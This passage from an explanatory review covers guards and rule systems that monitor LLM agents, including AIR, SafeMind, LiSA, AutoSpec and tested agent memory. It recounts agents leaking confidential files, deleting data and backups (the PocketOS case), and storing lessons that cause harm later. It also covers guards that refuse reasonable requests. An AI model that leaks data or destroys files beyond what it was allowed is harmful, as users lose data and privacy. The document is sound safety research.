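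Written rules carried over well to new tasks with the same kinds of risk. But the rules came from descriptions of the same risk categories that Xiao and colleagues used for testing, so they tested the rules on new tasks but not on new kinds of risk. They report that a rule usually covers a group of similar tasks, and that a different pattern of risk usually needs another rule. Guarantees for families of related tasks have a similar limit, since they don't extend to tasks outside the family.

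Rules that GPT-5 wrote from a few examples detected 84.6% of incidents in coding, 96.0% in household tasks and 88.6% in web browsing. Some rules were too narrow. For example, a rule against putting a metal fork in the microwave could miss other dangerous objects. Others were too vague, such as a warning that a microwave may cause a fire, and vague rules raise the number of false alarms. A few required the agent to do something impossible, like restoring a deleted file.

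A more serious problem for first attempts is that AIR checks for an incident after the action, when a confidential file may already be online. It then writes a second rule that blocks similar plans. On the coding tasks, these new rules prevented a repeat of the incident in 535 of the 567 cases. To protect the first attempt, somebody would have to write the blocking rule before the incident.

#### Facts, order and deadlines

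*SafeMind* (2025), a study of robots controlled by language models, divides safety constraints into three types. A factual constraint must hold in every state, such as keeping hands out of a blender while the blade is spinning. A causal constraint requires one action to come before another, such as releasing the pressure before opening a pressure cooker. A temporal constraint sets a time window for an action, such as turning off the stove within two steps.

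A system can check a factual constraint on any task by looking at the current state. For a causal constraint, it also needs to know what it has already done, and for a temporal one, it needs to plan ahead to meet the deadline. Factual constraints should therefore be the easiest to reuse on a new task. This argument rests only on the definitions, though, and the pressure cooker is a partial counterexample because the steps for using it come in the same order in every kitchen.

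*SafeMind* also describes a store of written constraints, each with its reason, such as keeping electronic devices away from water because water can cause a short circuit. A robot retrieves the constraints that fit its plan and surroundings. Including the reason seems useful for new tasks, since a robot that knows about short circuits may be able to apply the rule to a device the rule doesn't name.

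### Guards that learn from a few reports

Rules written in advance can't cover every local custom. Colleagues may share a meeting schedule freely but need authorisation to share a client's insurance details, and another company may set different limits. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that learns such limits from users' reports. The guard is a language model that allows or refuses each proposed action. Its parameters stay fixed, and only the rules in its memory change.

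At the end of each day, a stronger model turns the reported mistakes into at most three broad rules. LiSA also looks for groups of similar cases with different correct answers and writes narrower rules for them. In one example, it was acceptable to mention that a friend had attended a public lecture, but not that he had attended a meeting of a fringe group.

#### How much evidence a broad rule needs

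Before LiSA uses a new broad rule, it counts the cases that support the rule ($s$) and the cases that contradict it ($c$). If all accuracies between 0 and 1 were equally likely before the count, the rule's accuracy on future cases now follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+c$. LiSA uses the rule if, under this distribution, there is at least a 95% probability that the accuracy is 0.55 or higher.

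With no contradictions, the estimate is

$$0.05^{1/(s+1)}.$$

One supporting case gives a rule a score of 0.22, and four give it 0.549, just below the threshold. Five give it 0.61, so the guard can start using the rule. A rule with one contradiction needs seven supporting cases. Kim and colleagues don't rely on a simple success rate because it would be 100% after a single supporting case.

However, the count can overstate the evidence. All the mistakes reported on one day are grouped together, and a new rule starts with one supporting case for each report in the group that has the same correct answer as the rule. Suppose the guard should have allowed something in all six of the first day's reports, but only two concern public lectures. A rule that allows people to discuss public lectures would start with six supporting cases and pass the threshold at once.

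#### Results with little data

Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use on three sets of privacy and safety decisions, with 50 or 60 decisions a day. The guard learned the correct answer only when it made a mistake. The team then tested it on scenarios it had never learned from. The table shows the average F1 score on the last day, with a small Gemini model as the guard. F1 combines the share of the guard's refusals that were correct with the share of cases needing refusal that it refused. The score here averages that result with the same calculation for allowed actions. A perfect score is 1.

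| What the guard learns | All reports correct | 10% of reports wrong | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Individual past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Broad rules helped most when the reports were correct, but one wrong report could affect many later decisions. Individual cases spread errors less, but the guard also learned less from them. LiSA kept most of its advantage even when a fifth of the reports were wrong. With the same share of wrong reports but no evidence threshold, its score fell to 0.854. When all reports were correct, the threshold hardly mattered and the local rules produced more of the gain.

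These are strong results for so little data, but real use would be harder. In the simulation, the guard received a report for every mistake. Real users will probably notice when a guard refuses a reasonable request, but they may never hear about a leak it allowed. Their reports would then push the guard towards being too permissive. The F1 score also gives no extra weight to leaks, so it can't show whether the remaining mistakes are the harmful kind. On the first day, LiSA has no reports, so a new user gets only the original guard.

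#### Editing expert rules

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, start from rules that experts have already written, so their system has some local protection from the first day. Suppose a rule blocks every command that destroys files, and users keep marking the deletion of temporary files as safe. AutoSpec can add an exception, so the rule becomes

$$\text{destructive command} \ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{temporary file}.$$

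Ma and colleagues report that the safety rules AutoSpec revises also work on unseen tasks. In each round, AutoSpec finds the runs that the current rules classify wrongly and looks for properties that distinguish the missed dangers from the false alarms. It tries edits that use those properties and keeps the best one if it improves the score. After four or five rounds, the revised rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 for coding and 0.93 for household robots on 291 recorded runs. False alarms fell by up to 94%.

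AutoSpec produces a short formula that an engineer can read and correct, which is an advantage over LiSA's rules in ordinary language. But AutoSpec can only combine properties from a fixed list of 16 to 24 in each area. If the list doesn't include "this command also deletes the backups", no edit to the formula can produce a rule about backups. LiSA could write such a rule, but only after somebody reported the problem.

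### How a lesson from one episode can harm the next task

Many agents also write lessons for themselves. Suppose an agent tries to book a round trip but forgets the date of the flight home, so the booking fails. It stores the lesson "always fill in a return date". This helps with the next round trip, but a customer who wants a one-way ticket may now get a flight home they didn't ask for.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, studied this problem by comparing an agent with and without each new lesson. They used four groups of cases: the original task with small changes, near-transfer cases, boundary cases and tasks that the agent could already do. Near-transfer cases need the same behaviour in a new setting, like a return trip to another city. Boundary cases look similar but need different behaviour, like the one-way ticket. For each group $C$, the effect of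 a lesson $u$ is

$$\Delta_C(u) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\big[J(\text{agent with } u,\ x) - J(\text{agent},\ x)\big],$$

where $J$ is the score on case $x$. If the booking lesson raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9 on near-transfer cases and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.4 on boundary cases, its effects are +0.4 and −0.5.

Many lessons helped on near-transfer cases but did damage on boundary cases. Broad lessons did more damage than specific ones. Keeping every lesson that improved the original task didn't solve the problem, because errors accumulated as the agent stored more lessons. Narrowing a lesson often solved it, for instance by limiting the lesson to customers who ask for a return trip.

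#### Testing a lesson before storing it

Tang and colleagues then built a system that tests each lesson before storing it. The agent has to write down when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what effect to expect, and how to check for that effect. The system tries the lesson on 8 cases where it should help, 16 chosen to make it fail, and 16 that the agent already solves. It stores the lesson only if the average gain is at least 3 percentage points, no more than 5% of the second group fail, and the average loss on the third group is at most 1 point. If the failures have something in common, the system can narrow the lesson once and test it again.

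In one analysis, the system kept 104 of 380 lessons. These raised scores by an average of 10.8 points on the cases they were meant to help, and failed on 1.3% of the cases near their limits that were meant to break them. Another 101 lessons also passed the test for usefulness, but the system rejected them as unsafe, and they failed on 22.8% of the cases meant to break them. An agent that tested only for usefulness would have kept these too, nearly doubling the size of its memory.

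Without the cases designed to make lessons fail, the share of stored lessons that later did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. The success rate on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, fell only from 39.8% to 37.4%, so developers who watched only the success rate could easily miss that the share of harmful lessons had nearly tripled.

"Harm" here mostly means a lower score on a later task, which may be less serious than a leak or a deleted file. The default test has only 16 cases, so one failure is 6.25% and a lesson must pass every case to meet the 5% limit. Even then, its true failure rate could be as high as 17%, the 95% upper bound if the cases were independent. The lessons that the system kept failed on some cases, so the analysis apparently used larger tests.

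Testing a lesson requires running 40 cases, each with and without the lesson, and checking the results automatically. This is practical in a benchmark or a copy of a database, but in a live inbox the tests themselves could send the wrong emails. Tang and colleagues also point out that their statistical guarantee covers only cases like those tested, so the agent could still violate a kind of boundary that the tests left out.

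### What moves and what has to be learned locally

The imitation experiments and the results for written rules conflict less than they seem to. Slutzky and colleagues' student had to infer both the rule and how to apply it from examples, while Xiao and colleagues' agent was given the rule and only had to recognise when it applied. To compare the two directly, researchers could give the small student the seven written rules and test it again on the same six unseen tasks. If the gap remained, the difficulty would lie in applying rules to new tasks, and writing more rules wouldn't help much.

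Until somebody runs that test, the rules most likely to transfer are general prohibitions and warnings about known hazards. For example, an agent should not put metal in a microwave in any kitchen or post a password on any public website. The *SEAM* tests suggested that agents often already know these dangers but fail to connect them to what they are doing.

Permissions apply much more narrowly. One user's approval to delete old invoices doesn't cover another user's invoices, or the same user's contracts. "This user doesn't mind deletions" is the kind of broad lesson that did damage in Tang and colleagues' study. There is a good case for requiring more evidence before a guard generalises a permission than before it generalises a prohibition, since a wrong refusal usually wastes some time and a wrong permission can destroy the data. LiSA lets operators set separate thresholds for the two.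 Under its formula, a threshold of 0.9 for permissions would require 28 supporting cases without a contradiction, compared with five at the standard setting. Kim and colleagues haven't shown that separate thresholds reduce harmful mistakes, because most of the rules in their simulations soon had too much support for the threshold to matter.

Some rules about the order of steps apply everywhere, while others apply only in some settings. Pressure must be released before a pressure cooker is opened because of physics, so an agent can use that rule in new tasks. But whether a manager must approve a refund before or after the agent issues it depends on the company, and an agent that guesses from a previous company's procedure may get it wrong.

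Unusual consequences are the hardest to learn from other tasks. "Don't delete production data without a backup" is a sound general rule, and PocketOS had backups. But an agent could follow that rule and still lose everything if it didn't know that a single request would delete the backups too. The PocketOS agent could have learned this from the hosting provider's documentation or from a person, and a short period of read-only exploration might have revealed it.
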